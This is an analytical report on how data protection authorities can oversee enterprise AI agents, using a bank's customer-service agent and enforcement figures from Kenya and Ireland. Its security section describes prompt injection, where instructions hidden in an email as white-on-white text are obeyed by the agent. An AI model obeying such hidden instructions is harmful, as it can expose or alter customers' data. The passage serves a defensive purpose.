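# Overseeing enterprise AI agents where regulators have limited enforcement capacity

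## Enterprise AI agents and the authorities that oversee them

An enterprise AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks for a company, using the company's tools, accounts and data, with only occasional human approval. A chatbot answers a customer's question, while an agent can also look up the customer's record, change it, issue a refund and send the reply. Companies use agents in customer service, accounting, recruitment, sales and programming. Many buy them from a vendor, often one based abroad. The vendor supplies the agent or the model or platform it runs on, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the agent in its own business.

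Most of the data an enterprise AI agent handles is about people, so oversight tends to fall to the data protection authority (the "authority" from here on), the public body that enforces a country's law on personal data. According to the World Bank's *Data protection in development*, regulators in low- and middle-income countries face severe capacity constraints that make it harder to investigate breaches, impose penalties and give guidance.

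### One customer's message, step by step

Suppose a bank in a country with a small regulator uses a foreign vendor's AI agent to answer customer mail and amend accounts. A customer writes that she has moved, that a shop charged her card twice while she was in hospital, and that she wants the second charge refunded.

The agent splits the request into subtasks: checking who is writing, updating the address and looking into the charge. It calls other software for each one, runs the steps in between without asking anyone, and changes its plan if, for example, the address lookup finds nothing. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from other AI by these traits and by their power to change things outside the system itself. It describes a typical customer-service agent in a similar way, as connected to the customer database, the ticketing system, the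 payment gateway and the mail server.

Data protection law sorts the companies involved by role. The controller decides why and how personal data are used, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A processor can hire a further processor, known as a sub-processor. In the bank's case the data would typically travel like this:

| Step | Who handles the data | Where | Usual role |
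| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The message reaches the bank's mailbox | The bank | In the country | Controller |
| The agent's software picks it up and adds the customer's record and recent payments | The platform vendor | Usually abroad, in the vendor's cloud | Processor |
| The platform sends all this to a language model, which returns the next action | The model provider | Abroad, perhaps in a different company's cloud | Sub-processor |
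| The agent checks the new address with a lookup service | An outside tool | Either | Processor |
| The agent queries the charge with the card network | An outside tool | Often abroad | Usually a controller in its own right |
| The agent amends the account and replies | The bank | In the country | Controller |
| Copies stay in the agent's memory and in logs | Every party above | Both | Disputed if a vendor uses them for its own ends |

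The agent usually calls the model again after each action, so it may send the customer's details across the border several times before she gets an answer. Those details include her hospital stay, which isn't needed to refund a card payment.

Chains like this are already on the market. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, customers' administrators can switch on models from outside companies, which act as sub-processors. One is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm's account of the arrangement, describes data passing from Microsoft's cloud to Anthropic's servers in Amazon's cloud. The contract terms bar Anthropic from training its models on the data. A deployer that signed only with Microsoft therefore has its customers' data with Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon.

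A vendor's commitments about where data is kept and processed may not cover every model or service it offers. Microsoft commits to keeping European customers' data within an "EU Data Boundary", and it offers some other customers processing within their own country. In early 2026 it excluded the Anthropic models from both commitments and left them off by default for customers in the EU and the UK. In April 2026 it added Copilot Studio to its list of services that send some data out of the EU boundary on an ongoing basis. A bank in a small market has less bargaining power than European customers, and it should probably assume that its customers' data leave the country unless the contract rules that out.

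### Who answers for what the agent does

The fullest treatment of data protection roles by an authority is *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), published by Spain's AEPD. The AEPD imagines the same work being done without the agent. The analysis of purpose and necessity is the same whether an office assistant, a contracted travel agency or an agent books an employee's travel. A company that supplies the whole agent as a service is a processor, like the travel agency.

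Each outside tool an agent uses needs to be classified separately. A service that only tells the agent its opening hours, and cannot link the query to a person, has no data protection role. A service that receives personal data in order to do part of the bank's work is a processor. An organisation that receives the data for its own purposes, as an insurer does when a clinic sends it a claim, is a separate controller.

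One of several remaining disputes concerns vendors that reuse the data passing through their systems, for instance to retrain a model or improve security. The AEPD accepts that such reuse may be lawful, but it serves purposes other than the bank's, and under the GDPR (the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the model for many other data laws) a processor that sets its own purposes becomes a controller for them. Contracts often settle this in writing, but it is hard for the bank to check whether the vendor follows the contract, and harder for the authority.

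A second dispute, about autonomy, is whether the bank "decided" how the data were used if the agent picked a tool that nobody at the bank chose. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a legal analysis that covers UK data protection and financial regulation, argues that it did, because a controller that deploys a system able to settle such matters by itself cannot separate the system's acts from its own decision to deploy it. The paper cites the case of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that French, British, Italian and Greek authorities held responsible for the automated scraping of over three billion images. The precedent only partly fits the bank. It shows that automation does not excuse a company from responsibility, but because Clearview ran its own scraper for its own business, the case does not settle how a deployer and a vendor should share responsibility.

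*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the GDPR and India's data protection act, which both treat the agent as the controller's instrument, with any processor bound by contract. It adds that establishing who is liable for the processing does not establish whether a given action was authorised, proportionate or reversible. If the agent refunds the wrong charge or sends one customer's statement to another, the bank is answerable, but somebody still has to work out what happened.

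The practical objection is that the bank controls very little, because it takes a standard product on the vendor's terms and cannot inspect the model. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that agents widen existing information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. In its 2026 report on agentic AI, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) lists assigning controller and processor roles along the supply chain among the new risks, but maintains that organisations remain responsible for the agents they deploy. The ICO observes that deployers still control whether to deploy at all and how much risk to accept.

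Authorities have applied that logic to ordinary contractors. In *Your AI Doesn't Know Where It Is*, a 2026 talk on privacy law in the Asia-Pacific region, Carter describes a Thai hospital that hired a contractor to destroy patient records. The contractor took them home, and they ended up as food wrappers. Thailand's authority fined the hospital 1.21 million baht and the contractor 16,940 baht. The rule is attractive to a small authority because the controller is a local company with an address and a licence to lose, but processors abroad hold much of the evidence.

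### Why data protection law is often the only binding law

Few laws address AI agents directly. The best-known AI statute, the EU's AI Act, doesn't define them and imposes few duties on a bank's customer-service agent. Most agents count as "AI systems" under the Act, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, but most of its duties apply only to systems classed as high-risk. In the mapping by Nannini and colleagues, a customer-service agent is subject to the GDPR and to a duty to tell people they are dealing with AI. It becomes high-risk if the deployer uses it in decisions on credit or insurance. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

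Many other countries have no AI statute. Singapore's AI framework is voluntary, and Indonesia was still drafting its national AI roadmap in mid-2026. Most countries do have data protection laws. The World Bank cites a count of 167 by David Banisar of the London School of Economics. Carter writes in a slide presentation that "Privacy law IS the AI law", and several African authorities already use data protection law to regulate AI.

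The claim needs qualifying for the bank, because banking supervisors have rules on outsourcing and on how firms treat customers. In the UK, named senior managers are also personally accountable for meeting the outcomes the financial regulator requires. Contract and consumer law apply too. A clinic, shop or recruitment firm using the same agent would usually have no such supervisor looking at its systems, so the data protection authority may well be the only public body with binding rules on how the agent handles people's information.

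### What the law requires of the bank

GDPR-style laws differ in detail, but a common core applies to the customer's message.

The bank needs a lawful basis (a legally recognised ground) for using the data. In the AEPD's view, the bank needs no new basis to replace a clerk with an agent that does exactly the same work, but it does need one for any additional processing. The customer's contract with the bank covers answering her message. Storing that message in the agent's long-term memory to serve other customers better is a different use, which the bank would have to justify separately.

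Security is harder because anyone can email the bank, and an attacker can hide instructions in a message, for example as white text on a white background. The agent may obey them as soon as it reads the message, which security researchers call prompt injection. The AEPD adopts a rule of thumb from browser security that, without human supervision, an agent should never combine exposure to unvetted input, access to sensitive data and the ability to act. Its example of a set-up that nobody should permit is an agent that answers email automatically and has free access to the user's systems. The bank's agent, as described so far, is set up this way. The obvious fix is to have a person approve account changes, but the bank would then lose part of the saving for which it bought the agent.

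Before using people's data in high-risk ways, a controller must write an impact assessment, which analyzes the risks to those people. According to the AEPD, whether using an agent requires one depends on the processing, and a controller that already has an assessment should review it. A bank that gives a new kind of system access to every customer's account would struggle to argue that it doesn't need an assessment.

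The GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Freezing an account on suspicion of fraud is probably such a decision, while correcting an address is not. Refusing a refund may be one, depending on the sum and the customer's circumstances. The bank has to decide in advance which actions count and set this in the agent's configuration, because the agent moves between the two kinds of action within the same conversation.

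Data transfers abroad need safeguards, typically contract clauses approved by the authority or a finding that the destination protects data adequately. The bank must also record the transfers and tell customers about them. If the safeguards are missing, the AEPD advises redesigning the agent or choosing another. Many laws also require a written agreement with each processor; Carter cites Thailand's and Indonesia's.

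All these duties rest on assumptions that Nyitray lists in *Privacy governance was not built for agents*: that a company can define its purposes beforehand, map its data flows, and establish a legal basis before collecting anything, and that a human is somewhere in the loop. An agent that selects its own tools makes each of these assumptions less reliable, and how much less depends on how the deployer sets it up. A bank that limits the agent to a fixed list of tools can map its data flows almost as well as before, and the ICO found that choices about which data and tools a system can reach affect how the law applies. However, an authority cannot tell a tightly configured agent from a loosely configured one without inspecting how it is set up.

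### What an authority can do, and what it needs

Authorities generally have some mix of four powers. They can investigate by demanding documents or inspecting premises. They can issue orders, including stop orders, which require a company to stop processing personal data or to delete it. They can impose fines, and they can refer a case to a court or prosecutor. In some countries, referral is the only way to secure a serious penalty.

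The mix of enforcement powers varies widely. In Carter's comparison, Singapore's authority can fine a company up to a million Singapore dollars or 10 per cent of its annual turnover in the country. New Zealand's direct penalty is capped at 10,000 New Zealand dollars per offence. A tribunal there can award up to 350,000 per complainant, but only if someone brings a private action. In 2024, Australia gave its authority search and seizure powers and the power to issue compliance notices without going to court.

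If the customer complained that the agent had sent her hospital details to a stranger, an investigator would ask the bank for its contract with the vendor, its impact assessment and, most importantly, the action log, which records what the agent did, which data and tools it used, and on whose authority it acted. How far the investigator gets depends on the authority's enforcement capacity, meaning the staff, money, skills, legal powers and independence that let it detect breaches and enforce its orders. The authority needs staff to open the complaint and skills to tell from the log whether the cause was an attack, a careless configuration or a fault in the model. It needs money to hire outside experts and defend its orders on appeal. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, so a well-run authority with weak legal powers can establish all the facts and still be unable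 to make the bank change anything.

Independence is an authority's most important attribute when the bank is state-owned or the government is trying to attract investment from the vendor. In these cases, an authority inside a ministry may have ample powers but strong incentives not to use them.

### No authority, an outmatched one, or a small one

Some countries, including Indonesia, have a data protection law but no working authority. Indonesia's law came fully into force in October 2024, and since late 2022 the government has been drafting the regulation that would create the authority. In July 2026 a deputy minister expected the text in about two months (Antara News, *Indonesia to set up independent personal data protection agency*, 2026). In September a new government regulation clarified companies' duties, but enforcement was still waiting for the president to approve the authority (Juwita,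 *New data rules could unlock cross-border data flows*, 2026). On 4 November the final draft was with the president, and the communications ministry, which supervises in the meantime, was preparing a task force for the handover (Harian Jogja, *Kemkomdigi Siapkan Satgas Jelang Pembentukan Badan Pengawas Data Pribadi*, 2026). Businesses seem to expect the change. Later that month, the chamber of commerce launched an association of data protection officers to prepare companies for stricter enforcement early in 2027 (Wibowo, *Kadin Luncurkan Asosiasi DPO Indonesia, Perkuat Proteksi Data Pribadi Dunia Usaha*, 2026).

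An Indonesian bank deploying the agent today therefore has all the duties described above, but no specialised body checks whether it meets them. The ministry can act under other laws, as it did in 2025 when it suspended an iris-scanning company's permit under licensing rules. But the same ministry also speaks for the government's plans to build data centres and support AI developers. The new authority may not be independent of the ministry. The deputy minister said that the body would work independently and that all its reports would go to the president through the ministry.

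It is unclear how many other countries are in this position, because the World Bank post counts laws, not working authorities. Carter calls enforcement "theoretical" in both Indonesia and Vietnam, but in Vietnam's case the reason is doubt about the status of its newer law, not the lack of an authority. Any list would date quickly, since a single signature could remove Indonesia from it.

At the other end, some larger authorities are still outmatched by the firms they supervise. Spain's has staff who can write a 71-page technical guide to agents, but that expertise does not give it access to a model provider's servers in another country or the money for years of appeals. Gardhouse and colleagues find a similar shortage among the bodies that are to enforce the AI Act: overseeing agents takes deep technical expertise and costly institutions, which governments currently struggle to provide.

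The bank's country lies between the two. Its authority has an office, a head, legal powers and perhaps a few people who can read an action log. These people are also responsible for every other bank, hospital, telecoms company and ministry in the country. To trace the misdirected reply to its source, they would need records from at least three companies, some of them abroad, and their other cases would have to wait while they requested them.

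## What theory predicts for a regulator with a small budget

An authority with a few investigators can examine only a small share of the organisations it supervises. Most of its effect has to come from the rest, which may comply because they fear they could be next. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) gives the standard economic account of when this works. It assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from other uses of his time and money. A higher chance of conviction or a heavier punishment lowers that expected gain.

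In Becker's model, more convictions take more police and court time, so the best policy tolerates some offences because preventing them would cost more than the harm they do. An authority that leaves many small breaches alone therefore isn't necessarily failing, but on this account it is failing if firms with serious breaches also have little to fear.

### The expected penalty

Applied to data protection, the model predicts that a firm complies when the expected penalty exceeds what the firm saves by breaking the rule. The expected penalty is a product of four terms:

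*expected penalty = chance of inspection × chance that the inspection finds the breach × share of the fine collected × size of the fine*

Suppose a bank saves $10,000 a year by running its agent without the required access limits, action log or human approval of account changes. The authority inspects one bank in ten each year, spots the breach half the time, imposes fines of $50,000 and collects 80 per cent of them. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × $50,000, or $2,000 a year, so the bank is on average $8,000 a year better off breaking the rule.

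Because the terms multiply, one very small term can make the product small even when the others are large. Ireland's authority has fined large technology companies more than €4 billion since 2020 but has collected €17.5 million, less than half of one per cent, according to the Irish Examiner's *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge Irish fine*. Business Recorder reports that companies have delayed all but two of its completed investigations with long court challenges. The authority may still collect some of the money, but a fine that a company might pay in six years deters less than one it has to pay now. A court can also cancel a fine, as happened to the €15 million that Italy's authority imposed over ChatGPT (described by Cross-Border Data Forum). Nigeria's case against Meta ended in a settlement, with the authority's fine uncollected.

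In a later lecture, Becker points out that a state can spend less on catching offenders and keep the expected punishment the same by punishing those it catches more severely. A regulator with a small budget might therefore try rare but very large fines. But the four terms aren't independent. A bigger fine gives the company more reason to appeal and the court more reason to find it disproportionate, so the share collected may fall as the fine grows. Becker also notes in the original essay that people with judicial experience commonly think the probability of punishment matters more than its severity.

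### Kenya's cap and Kenya's register

Kenya makes a convenient worked example because its fine cap is simple and its register gives a count of supervised organisations. Section 63 of the *Data Protection Act*, in Kenya Law's official text, limits a fine to five million shillings or, for an "undertaking", 1 per cent of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower. (The GDPR takes the higher of its two limits.) The *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025) from Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) puts five million shillings at about $41,000. *Kenya’s Plan to Tighten Data Protection Compliance Unveiled in ODPC’s 2025–2029 Strategy* (Gichana, 2025) reports that the ODPC had registered 7,223 controllers and processors by mid-2025.

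A firm that saves $10,000 a year by breaking a rule, and faces a $41,000 fine, will be deterred only if it expects at least a 24 per cent chance of paying the fine each year. If every registered organisation were breaking the rule, the ODPC would have to impose about 1,760 maximum fines a year to create that risk. This assumes that every inspection finds the breach and every firm pays in full. If inspectors miss half the breaches and the ODPC collects 80 per cent of the money, it would need about 4,400 inspections a year, leading to 2,200 fines.

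Dawan Africa's *ODPC issues 184 compensation orders to data protection complainants* (2026) reports that the ODPC imposed its first fine in December 2022 and had issued 20 penalty notices by January 2026, or six or seven a year. At that rate, the expected penalty for each registrant is about $37 a year, even if every fine is the maximum. The three fines in Clyde & Co's *Data protection compliance in Kenya* (2023) were smaller, ranging from 1.85 to 4.55 million shillings. With so few cases, each fine would have to be about $11 million to deter a registrant from taking the $10,000 saving.

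The "whichever is lower" rule further weakens the ODPC's ability to deter violations. A company with a turnover of 50 million shillings faces a fine of at most 500,000 shillings, or about $4,100, so even a certain fine would not outweigh a $10,000 saving. A company that size would probably save less than $10,000, though. If a large bank saves several salaries by dropping human approval of account changes, the saving may exceed the maximum fine of $41,000, and then no frequency of inspection would deter it.

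The ODPC reads the turnover limit narrowly. In *Mulla Pride Limited v Office of the Data Protection Commissioner* (2025), reported by Kenya Law, a digital lender challenged a fine of 2.975 million shillings. The ODPC's counsel argued that the limit helps only companies that have given the ODPC proof of their turnover, and that any other company faces the flat cap.

### Getting more out of a few cases

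The calculation behind the gap between seven fines and 1,760 assumes that the authority spreads its effort evenly and uses only fines. The table relaxes both assumptions but keeps the $10,000 saving, perfect detection and full payment. The costs of publicity and of a stop order are illustrative, and a real firm's costs could be very different.

| What the authority does | Loss to a firm it catches | Firms covered | Cases needed a year |
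| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imposes the maximum fine | $41,000 | 7,223 | About 1,760 |
| Adds publicity that costs the firm as much again | $82,000 | 7,223 | About 880 |
| Imposes the maximum fine within a targeted group | $41,000 | 100 | About 24 |
| Adds a stop order that costs the firm $100,000 | $141,000 | 100 | About 7 |

Six or seven cases a year have almost no effect when spread across the whole register, but they might be enough for a hundred firms. An authority can make them go further by announcing the order in which it will pursue firms. If it promises to pursue the largest bank first, that bank has good reason to comply, and the authority can then use the case on the next bank. This only works if inspections reliably find breaches and the banks believe the promise. The authority must also be independent, because the largest deployers tend to have political allies, and Gichana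 lists political interference among the ODPC's difficulties.

Targeting is cheapest when the authority can see the breach from its own office. In August 2026 the ODPC published a list of organisations whose registration had expired and gave them 14 days to renew, according to Capital FM's *ODPC gives data handlers 14 days to renew expired certificates* (2026). Detection is nearly certain, and compliance is cheap because a large organisation pays 25,000 shillings for a certificate that lasts 24 months. A 5 per cent chance of the maximum fine would outweigh that fee even for a company with a turnover of 50 million shillings. But the register shows only whether a certificate is missing, not whether an agent is badly configured.

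Publicity adds a loss that the statutory cap doesn't limit, and it changes how likely firms think they are to get caught, which is what matters in the model. In allAfrica's *Kassait* (2026), the outgoing commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, recalls that some institutions answered the ODPC's early letters by asking "Who are you?" Those institutions must have had little fear of a fine.

Compensation orders require firms to pay the person harmed, and complainants detect some of the violations. The ODPC had made 184 such orders by January 2026. Data Protection Africa's *Fines Database*, an unofficial tracker, puts their total at about $502,000, which suggests roughly $2,700 an order. Kenyan firms paid out over 30 million shillings in 2025, according to TechTrendsKE's *ODPC Signals Tighter Privacy Enforcement as Payouts Hit Sh30 Million*. That is about $34 a year per registered organisation, which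 roughly doubles the expected penalty but still leaves it very small.

For agents, though, compensation could grow much faster than fines. An agent with a faulty setting can make the same mistake with every customer, and a thousand successful claims at the average amount would cost the bank $2.7 million. Customers would have to know about the mistake to claim, and they probably would if a stranger received their statement, but probably not if a vendor abroad kept a copy.

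The ODPC's power to award compensation is also in doubt. In November 2026 the High Court set aside an award of 1.25 million shillings to a patient who had found a camera pointing at a clinic's examination table. The judge found that the Act does not expressly empower the commissioner to decide damages (Rijo, 2026, *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award*). The power comes from a 2021 regulation, whose validity the judge left to a separate case. In earlier appeals, the court upheld a 500,000-shilling order (Business Daily, *Moja Expressway loses appeal in use of former employee’s image*) but allowed an appeal against a 700,000-shilling one because the ODPC's process was flawed (MZIZI Africa, 2025).

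In the clinic's case, the order to take down the camera remained in force. A firm under a stop order loses whatever the processing was worth to it, so the order can hurt far more than a capped fine, and the authority does not have to collect any money. Section 49 of Kenya's Act also lets the commissioner prohibit or suspend a transfer of personal data abroad, which could cut a bank's agent off from a foreign model without any action against the model's provider.

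### Starting with persuasion

The deterrence model assumes that every firm calculates whether breaking the rules is worth the risk. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that only some firms do this, while others comply because they think they should or fail to comply out of ignorance. A regulator that punishes everyone from the start therefore wastes money on firms that would have complied anyway and makes them resentful. They said it should begin with advice and persuasion, move up through warnings and fines if a firm doesn't cooperate, and keep the power to shut down the few that never do. It should also step back down when a firm reforms. They drew this as a pyramid, with most of the regulator's work at the bottom.

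Kenya's practice looks much like this. Kassait says "Our mandate is not just punitive" in a report by Talk Africa, and the ODPC's *Data Bulletin* (2026) describes annual awards for organisations that comply well. When the ODPC sets a penalty, it considers whether the firm has offended before and whether it has tried to put things right. In the Mulla Pride case, the ODPC first wrote to the lender in October 2022 and wrote again in April 2023. It forwarded complaints in June, served an enforcement notice in August and imposed the fine in late September.

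Fining firms only after a warning weakens deterrence. In Kenya, as Clyde & Co explain, a firm is fined only if it fails to comply with an enforcement notice, which must allow at least 21 days. A firm can therefore skip its controls, save money until a notice arrives and then comply without risking the fine. It can still owe compensation for harm it has already done.

Ayres and Braithwaite thought persuasion worked best when the regulator had a severe sanction in reserve, which they called a "benign big gun". If that sanction isn't credible, the milder steps weaken too, because a firm that expects nothing to happen after the last warning has no reason to heed the earlier ones. The $41,000 fine is a weak threat to a large bank. Ignoring an enforcement notice can also bring two years in prison, but only after a prosecution and conviction. An order shutting down a bank's whole customer service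 would be severe enough, but the bank may doubt that the authority would do that to the bank's customers. A narrower order, such as one barring the agent from amending accounts, seems more believable.

Persuasion without a credible top sanction should still work on firms that didn't know the rules or never checked the agent's default settings. That could be most firms while the law and the technology are new. It shouldn't work on firms that have calculated that they gain more from breaking the rules than they expect to lose in penalties.

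### How agents change the terms

All of this reasoning applies to a clinic's camera as much as to an AI agent. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents strain oversight in ways earlier software did not. They base their argument on the EU's AI Act and address it to lawmakers elsewhere as well.

An agent's risk can change after deployment. The AI Act classifies many systems by their intended use before they reach the market, but what an agent can do depends on the tools and permissions it has at the time. An administrator can give the bank's agent access to loan files in a minute without updating the paperwork. In the formula, this lowers the chance that an inspection finds the breach, because the inspector may see only that day's configuration.

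Responsibility is also split among many parties, and the makers of third-party tools often fall outside the Act's main categories. Data protection law avoids that gap by holding the controller responsible, but the authority still has to gather evidence from several companies.

The remaining difficulty is regulators' reliance on periodic reports, which can be accurate when a company files them and out of date soon after. Kenya's 24-month registration certificate is an extreme case. An authority that works mainly from complaints depends less on such reports, because a complaint can arrive at any time, but it hears only about the breaches that people notice.

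These arguments show that agents are harder to oversee than static software, but not that they are harder to oversee than the people they replace. A bank's clerks also change how they work after hiring, some work for contractors, and nobody files daily reports on them.

### Whether action logs help

An agent might be easier to inspect than a clerk. A clerk can read a patient's details out of curiosity and repeat them to a friend, leaving at most one line in an access record. An agent acts through software calls, each of which can be recorded. With a complete action log, an inspector could search a year's work for every case in which medical details left the bank, without visiting it. That would raise the chance of finding a breach. If a log review took one day and a site visit ten, the same staff could also inspect ten times as many firms.

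Kenya's Act already gives the ODPC useful powers for this. When it investigates a complaint, the ODPC can demand electronic records in a legible form that it can take away, and anyone who knowingly gives it false information commits an offence.

The log has to exist first, and the law may not require one that is detailed enough. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that current governance frameworks do not require logs detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did across several tools. The log also has to be kept until someone asks for it. In the Kenyan clinic case, police seized the camera's recorder, but their forensic laboratory found that newer footage had overwritten the hour in question. The ODPC must apply to a court for an order to preserve data. Keeping every log for years would avoid this problem but create another large store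 of personal data.

Even a complete log at the bank covers only the bank's part of the chain. It can show what the agent sent to a model provider but not what the provider kept. It is also weak evidence about other deployers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) points out that instances of the same underlying system can have different tools and behave differently depending on their prompts. The companies that write the logs also have a reason to leave things out, so an authority would need some way to check for missing entries.

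The reply to Gardhouse and colleagues is therefore strongest for a single local deployer that must keep a full log, and weak for a chain of vendors abroad. Whether agents make inspection easier or harder depends largely on what records the law and the contracts require.

### What the arithmetic leaves open

The $10,000 saving in the Kenyan example is an assumption, and the results are proportional to it. If a free template or a safer default setting cut the cost of compliance to $1,000, the required number of maximum fines would fall from about 1,760 a year to 176. The number of firms is also uncertain, because the register omits organisations that should have registered but haven't.

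A low number of fines can also mean either that firms believe the threat and comply, or that they don't believe it and breaches are widespread but the authority finds only a few. Kenya's ODPC had issued 134 enforcement notices and 20 penalty notices by January 2026, which could mean that most firms obeyed the enforcement notices or that the ODPC often didn't follow them up.

The model doesn't show whether firms calculate the expected penalty, or what odds of being fined they assume. Some may overestimate the risk after reading about one fine. Others may comply because a foreign customer or parent company insists, and the authority would then need far fewer enforcement cases than the formula implies.

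Random inspections would answer part of this. If the ODPC inspected 100 organisations drawn at random from its register, and its inspectors could recognise breaches, it could estimate the share of registered organisations in breach to within about ten percentage points. Complaints can't provide that estimate because they come only from people who noticed that something had gone wrong.

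## What budgets, staff numbers and case counts show

Authorities publish some of the numbers used in the deterrence formula, mainly in annual reports and accounts. Kenya and Ireland are useful to compare because Kenya's ODPC is a young authority in a lower-middle-income country, while Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) serves a small, rich state where many large technology companies have their European headquarters.

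The Kenyan figures below come from the ODPC's annual report and accounts for the year to June 2025, published with the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*. The Irish figures come from the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and a summary of it by the law firm Matheson, *DPC Publishes Annual Report for 2025* (2026).

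| | Kenya (year to June 2025) | Ireland (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budget | 860.3 million shillings (about $7 million) | €29.1 million |
| Staff | About 100 | 295 |
| Incoming work | 2,071 complaints | 16,160 cases, of which 3,385 went on to complaint-handling |
| Work closed | 1,988 complaints "resolved" | 11,734 cases, 2,569 of them through complaint-handling |
| Breach notifications | 81 reviewed | 6,521 received |
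| Fines | 754,454 shillings received (about $6,000) | €530.8 million imposed |

Kenya's staff number is an inference from the auditor's remark that two employees with disabilities made up about 2 per cent of the workforce.

The workload per employee depends on what is counted. Kenya's ODPC received about 21 complaints per employee. Ireland's DPC received about 55 cases per employee, but its "cases" include requests for advice, and only about 11 per employee went on to complaint-handling. Kenya's office therefore looks either much less busy than Ireland's or nearly twice as busy. The two offices also have different duties, since the DPC leads the EU's supervision of several of the world's largest companies, while the ODPC runs a national register. EFDPO's *EDPB publishes Overview on resources made available by Member States* (2022), on the most recent overview of European authorities' budgets,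 includes the same caution about differences in their duties.

Kenya is also only one country, and its figures should not stand in for those of other low- and middle-income countries.

### What Kenya counts as "resolved"

By mid-2025 the ODPC had resolved 6,516 of the 6,817 complaints it had received, a rate of 96 per cent that Gichana calls a notable feat. The rate for the year to June 2025 was also 96 per cent. The ODPC counted its target as fully met because the 83 complaints still unresolved from that year had arrived late in it.

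The annual report doesn't define "resolved", but the word can't mean that the ODPC decided who was right, because the ODPC issued only 101 determinations (its formal decisions on complaints) that year. One determination may cover several complaints, but most of the 1,988 must have ended some other way. The safest reading is "closed". An authority can close a complaint because the law doesn't cover it, the complainant gives up, or the firm fixes the problem after a phone call. If the bank's agent had sent a customer's hospital details to a stranger, the customer would care a great deal which of these had happened.

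Between its creation and January 2026, the ODPC received 9,061 complaints, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). It issued 357 determinations and settled 84 cases through alternative dispute resolution, which together equal about 5 per cent of the complaints. It also made 184 compensation orders, or one for every 49 complaints.

The 2 per cent figure isn't a success rate, because some complaints have no merit, some people only want their data deleted, and some of the newest cases were still open. There were about half as many compensation orders as determinations, which suggests that complainants who get a formal decision fare reasonably well, though getting one seems to be the hard part. A yearly breakdown of closed complaints by outcome would resolve most of this uncertainty, and the ODPC presumably has the information.

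Ireland's figures also need careful reading. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) closed 78 per cent of its concluded cases without complaint-handling, but many of those were probably just questions that it answered.

### What Kenya's accounts reveal about priorities

Spending is a better guide to priorities than case counts. In the year to June 2025, the ODPC spent 149 million shillings on advertising, printing and awareness campaigns, 47 million on compliance and inspection, and 42 million on investigations and enforcement. These amounts exclude salaries, which totalled 205 million, so they understate the cost of work that is mostly staff time, such as reading files. Still, the government added 42 million shillings to the budget during the year, and that money was also for awareness.

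This may be sensible for a young authority, but awareness campaigns don't find misconfigured agents. The ODPC needs inspections to do that. It carried out 46 audits and inspections that year, 31 in the public sector and 15 in the private, equivalent to about 0.6 per cent of the 7,223 registered organisations used in the calculations above. The bank in the earlier example faced a 10 per cent chance of inspection each year, which was still far too low to deter it.

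The ODPC missed its target of 20 private-sector audits because, it reports, some firms could not afford the accredited auditors who conduct them. Clinics and small lenders might be less able to pay than large banks, so the firms with the weakest controls may also be the ones that escape an audit. The ODPC also made 50 separate assessments of controllers and processors, and it exceeded its target of 12 investigations after opening some itself where large volumes of personal data were at risk.

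The ODPC also took in far more from registration fees (57 million shillings) than from fines and penalties (about 0.75 million, less than a sixth of a single maximum fine). Lapsed registrations are easy to spot, and the ODPC also has a financial reason to chase them, because it puts 50 million shillings of its own revenue towards running costs.

The ODPC plans to spend more but has not secured the money. Its strategy for 2025 to 2029 would cost 12.6 billion shillings and has a funding gap of 3.7 billion, according to *Data protection office launches Sh12.6 billion privacy plan* (Njaaga, 2025). Even the remaining 8.9 billion would average about 1.8 billion a year, twice the current budget.

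### Figures that disagree

The auditor's opinion covers the ODPC's accounts but expressly excludes its performance figures, some of which contradict each other. The ODPC reports 53 enforcement notices and 7 penalty notices for the year in one place, but 16 and 20 in a table a few pages later. Seven penalty notices is more plausible, because seven months later the ODPC's total since its founding was also 20, and it had fined firms in earlier years. The ODPC also reports both that it dealt with 89 litigation matters and that no court case involved it.

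The size of the register matters more here, because the number of fines needed for deterrence rises in proportion to it. Gichana gave a figure of 7,223 in July 2025. Njaaga reported more than 11,000 the same month, and by January 2026 the ODPC had issued certificates to more than 15,000 entities. Renewals or expired certificates may explain some of the difference. If 11,000 is right, the ODPC would need about 2,700 maximum fines a year, instead of 1,760, to deter the $10,000 saving.

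### Why counts are a poor measure of compliance

Kenya has roughly ten times as many people as Ireland, yet Kenya's ODPC reviewed 81 breach notifications in a year in which Ireland's DPC received thousands. Differences in how often firms lose data surely don't explain the whole gap. Kenyan firms probably notice fewer breaches or report fewer of the ones they notice. A rise in Kenya's number could therefore be good news. So could a rise in complaints, which increase when firms behave worse but also when more people learn that they can complain.

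Harm that an authority prevents is even less visible in these statistics. If an inspector persuades a bank to require human approval before its agent changes an account, and this stops a hundred wrong refunds, the statistics show at most one inspection.

A simple correlation between budgets and results across countries would be a misleading guide to whether money helps, because Ireland's large budget and very large fines both result from the number of technology companies based there. Comparing one authority with itself over time is a little better. The DPC's budget rose by about €1 million in 2025, or just under 4 per cent, while the number of cases it concluded rose by 12 per cent and its concluded investigations of electronic marketing rose from 146 to 275. The DPC clearly got more done, but these figures do not show whether Irish firms sent less unlawful marketing as a result. Measuring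 that would take random samples of firms before and after a change in funding, ideally in several countries whose budgets grew at different times.

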